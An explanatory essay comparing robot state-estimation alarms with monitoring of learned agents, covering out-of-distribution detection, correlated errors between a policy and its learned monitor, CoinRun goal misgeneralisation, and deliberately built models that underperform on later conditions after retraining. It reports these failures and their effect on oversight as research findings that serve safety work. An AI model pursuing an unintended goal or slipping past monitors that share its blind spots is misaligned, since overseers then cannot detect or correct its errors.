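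A Kalman filter's alarm depends on an assumption about the sensor, such as a typical error of 10 cm, which engineers can check with a tape measure. A learned detector has no such assumption to check. Conformal calibration limits its false-alarm rate on runs like the recorded ones, but nobody knows beforehand how the detector will score an unfamiliar input.

A generative model learns how probable each possible image is, but it can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so its probability score can fail to flag a strange image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles that rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode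 the new animal and vehicle photographs and 2.39 bits for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the model rated a typical house number as more probable by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Two other kinds of generative model also rated the house numbers as more probable.

To see how this can happen, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a familiar image follows a standard bell curve. The sum of their squares, which is the image's NIS, then averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. A plain grey image with every value at zero has a sum of zero. It is the most probable image, yet no familiar image looks like it. An alarm would catch it only if it sounded for low sums as well as high ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced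 a test based on this idea, which caught several of the cases that earlier models had got wrong.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental. A detector should compare how probable an input is under some other source with how probable it is under the training data, but it has only the training data. In the paper's example, familiar readings follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings ranks a random unfamiliar reading as stranger than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, does so 92% of the time, because it ranks higher readings as stranger. But someone would have to know already where the unfamiliar readings lie to have a reason to choose the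 wrong model.

They also tested a classifier that, somewhat like an ensemble, tracks uncertainty about its weights. As they gave it a larger number of familiar images, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones because this uncertainty shrank.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that a detector can learn from familiar examples alone if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. It isn't enough that the two never overlap. With that gap, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples.

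The difficulty is that the detector can need a very large number of examples. If familiar inputs fill a range of 10τ in each of six dimensions, covering them takes at least 190,000 examples. With twelve dimensions, it takes at least 700 billion. If the range has no known limit, the detector still works eventually, but engineers cannot calculate when.

Filters have blind spots of this kind too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that a test which reduces an input to a single number generally cannot tell the training distribution from certain others. The NIS is such a number, and it can miss, for example, that someone has moved the robot along a featureless corridor. Engineers can often work out a filter's blind spots from its equations before the robot sets off, but they have no comparable way to list those of a trained network.

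### A missing concept

A kidnapped robot's true position is still on its map, so a few good readings can make that position the leading candidate even if its starting probability is tiny. If the starting probability were exactly zero, no number of readings would help, because the update step only multiplies it. A learned agent that lacks a concept effectively assigns zero probability to any situation it would need that concept to represent. Widening the agent's belief spreads probability only over the situations it can represent, which may not include the true one.

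Li and colleagues, for example, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on feature distance rated a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

To test whether a better score could fix such failures, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. The classifiers still made mistakes, which suggests that the features lacked the necessary information, though some of it may have been there in a form that these linear classifiers could not use. Larger models with broader training do better, but the improvement with scale is slow. On a hard set of images, the largest model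 they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5%.

A robot with an outdated map has much the same problem. If somebody has stacked pallets along a wall, spreading the robot's position estimate over the whole building will not add the pallets to the map. Mapping software can add them, because a map of occupied and free space can represent pallets as easily as walls, but it could not add a wet patch of floor, because the map does not record friction. So robots can lack concepts too, but engineers chose what the map can represent and can look up what it leaves out.

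### Monitors with the same blind spot

A laser altimeter and a radar altimeter work on different physical principles, so a fault in one need not affect the other. A policy and a monitor that learned from the same images may both miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers fail together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

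both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation makes a tenfold difference:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the maximum possible here) | 5% |

The two middle values come from their measurements. They had pairs of language models judge the same statements and counted the false statements that both models accepted. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But mixing families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate monitor may therefore help more than choosing one from a different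 developer.

Their results are also relevant to robot failure detectors that use a policy's internal features, such as SAFE. Using the language models' internal activity instead of their written answers cut the share of false statements that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the correlation did not fall (0.28 against 0.25), so the gain came entirely from greater accuracy.

Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

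All these figures come from language models answering questions, so they don't measure how often a camera-based monitor and a robot arm's policy will fail together. Engineers can measure that by injecting faults and counting how many both miss. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers, by asking about opposites. If two monitors each accept both "the gripper is holding the box" and "the gripper is empty", they must share a mistake. The check misses shared mistakes when both monitors accept only the false statement.

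Physical sensors are not automatically independent either. Engineers can also give a learned agent a physical check, such as a force sensor in the gripper that can detect when the shiny box has slipped, regardless of which images the policy trained on.

### An agent that knows where it is and goes to the wrong place

State-estimation alarms check for errors in an agent's picture of its surroundings, but an agent can have an accurate picture and still do the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent outside its training conditions but pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

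*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the tests, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

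The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.5%, simply by running into it.

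The state-estimation alarms from earlier sections would do little to help this agent. Its estimate of its position is correct. A world model should still predict the next frames well because the rules of movement are the same, so the innovations would stay normal. The agent consistently plans to keep running right, so a consistency check would have little to detect. A reset wouldn't help either, because the agent would start again from the left and run past the coin a second time. The only sign of error is that the predicted reward doesn't arrive, and by then the agent has reached the wall. Outside a game, there may be no reward signal to check.

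A novelty detector might still catch a coin in the middle of a level, since it is an unusual sight. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent that could ask for help from an expert agent trained on moved coins. The paper tried five triggers for asking based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and an anomaly detector that used either the raw image or the agent's internal features.

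Help of any kind improved the results. But the uncertainty triggers mostly went off at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked better than these triggers and about as well as the anomaly detector.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies for deciding when to ask for help, this time on the test levels, to see what was achievable. The policy that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and had learned to ask near ledges. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, so this is also a case of a missing concept. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, have since built a benchmark for testing when agents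 should hand over control.

Prevention has worked better than detection here. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also handled coins placed anywhere else.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training allows the problem. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, and each level is worth at most 1 point. An agent that always ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent. The paper's alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so that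 ignoring the coin lowers the training score much more. In grid-world experiments, this approach resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, though not in every case. It also needs a level generator that can move the coin and a reward that is still correct after the coin moves.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had not encountered together. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Agents can therefore behave predictably outside their training conditions, so monitors that look for erratic behaviour may not detect that conditions have changed.

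*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to a catastrophe, that many involve very simple systems, and that current language models can easily explain what such an agent is doing wrong. This is a reasonable objection to drawing large conclusions from the video game CoinRun. But the state-estimation alarm would still miss even a mild goal error, because it never checks the goal. If language models can explain these errors, a model that understands the intended goal could monitor the agent's progress instead. The video check that Agia tested works this way, using a written description of the task.

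A lost robot's destination is usually a pair of coordinates in memory. If somebody typed in the wrong ones, an engineer can read and correct them. The CoinRun agent's network has no such entry to read.

### Fallbacks outside their own limits

Engineers can calculate where a designed fallback works. If a wet floor halves the corridor robot's braking force, they can calculate that its stopping distance doubles. A learned fallback has no such formula, and, like the agent's normal policy, it may not have been trained on the situation that triggers it.

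In the block-pulling tests, Seo and colleagues also tried safety filters built with two existing learning methods meant to avoid optimistic estimates. One overrode 55% of the arm's actions, yet the arm failed in 41% of runs, the same as with no filter. The other overrode only 2% and reduced failures to 33%. Their own filter, UNISafe, did better, but they caution that the world model may mispredict even situations that UNISafe classes as familiar.

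A second learned monitor that checks the fallback has limits too, so it would also need checking. The chain of checks has to end in something simple, such as stopping and calling a person. A humanoid robot cannot stop in mid-fall, so its engineers have to rely on testing the learned fallback in many different falls.

Designed fallbacks can fail as well, as Hitomi's did, but a simulator run could have exposed its wrong settings beforehand.

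### No old normal to go back to

Once the corridor robot has found its position, its old map and models work as before. Other changes are slow and permanent. If wear reduces a robot's wheel radius by 1%, the robot overestimates its travel by about 1 m in every 100 m, and it continues to do so after relocalising. Engineers can handle this by adding the wheel radius to the quantities that the filter estimates, because they know which quantity is changing.

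Engineers can recalibrate a learned agent's alarm on recent runs, but this can hide a gradual change. If the scores that trigger the alarm rise by 1% a week and engineers reset the threshold every week, the alarm may stay silent while the scores rise by 68% in a year. Comparing recent runs with a fixed set of old recordings would reveal the trend.

Retraining, the natural remedy, may fix only the conditions that the new data cover. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The model used each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. Then they trained it further, rewarding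 only correct answers to A questions. Because this training selected Alice, accuracy rose to 63% on A questions and fell to zero on B questions, which were the same apart from the label.

Another of their models saw tasks marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its results for that year but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for 2026 but not for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year would see it improve each time, but it would still underperform the following year. Barzdukas and colleagues built this failure in deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, so their result shows only that such a failure is possible. Brown and Young's maze agents, which were not deliberately built to fail, kept some preferences from a first stage of training after a second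 stage with a different goal.

When a change is permanent, an alarm that never stops is no use, and the agent has to learn to cope. The aims of detecting change and coping with it can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones, such as noisy photographs, fell by more than 10%.

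### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about timing, physical independence and testing apply to learned agents unchanged, because they don't depend on how the agent makes its decisions. Lessons that use a filter's equations need a measured substitute for those equations. Lessons that assume a complete list of possible states, a goal that engineers can read, or an unchanged world don't apply.

| Lesson from robots | Does it transfer? | For a learned agent |
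|---|---|---|
| Keep the fallback independent of whatever has failed | Yes | Use separate sensors and simple controls where a safe stop exists |
| Limit how long software may reject contrary evidence | Yes | Apply the same limit to alarms that keep repeating |
| Act while the fallback can still work | Yes | Include the delay of a slow monitor |
| Set the alarm from the sensor's known noise | With a substitute | Calibrate on recorded runs, and test on faults as well |
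| Widen the belief | With a substitute | Plan cautiously with an ensemble, and collect data on what is missing |
| Compare independent sensors | With a substitute | Measure how often the agent and its monitor fail together |
| Know the fallback's limits | With a substitute | Test it from the states in which real alarms leave the agent |
| Search the map, because the true state is on it | No | The agent may have no representation of the true situation |
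| Treat accurate predictions as a sign that all is well | No | Check progress towards the intended goal separately |
| Return to normal work with the old models | No, if the change is permanent | Retrain, then test on old, current and expected future conditions |
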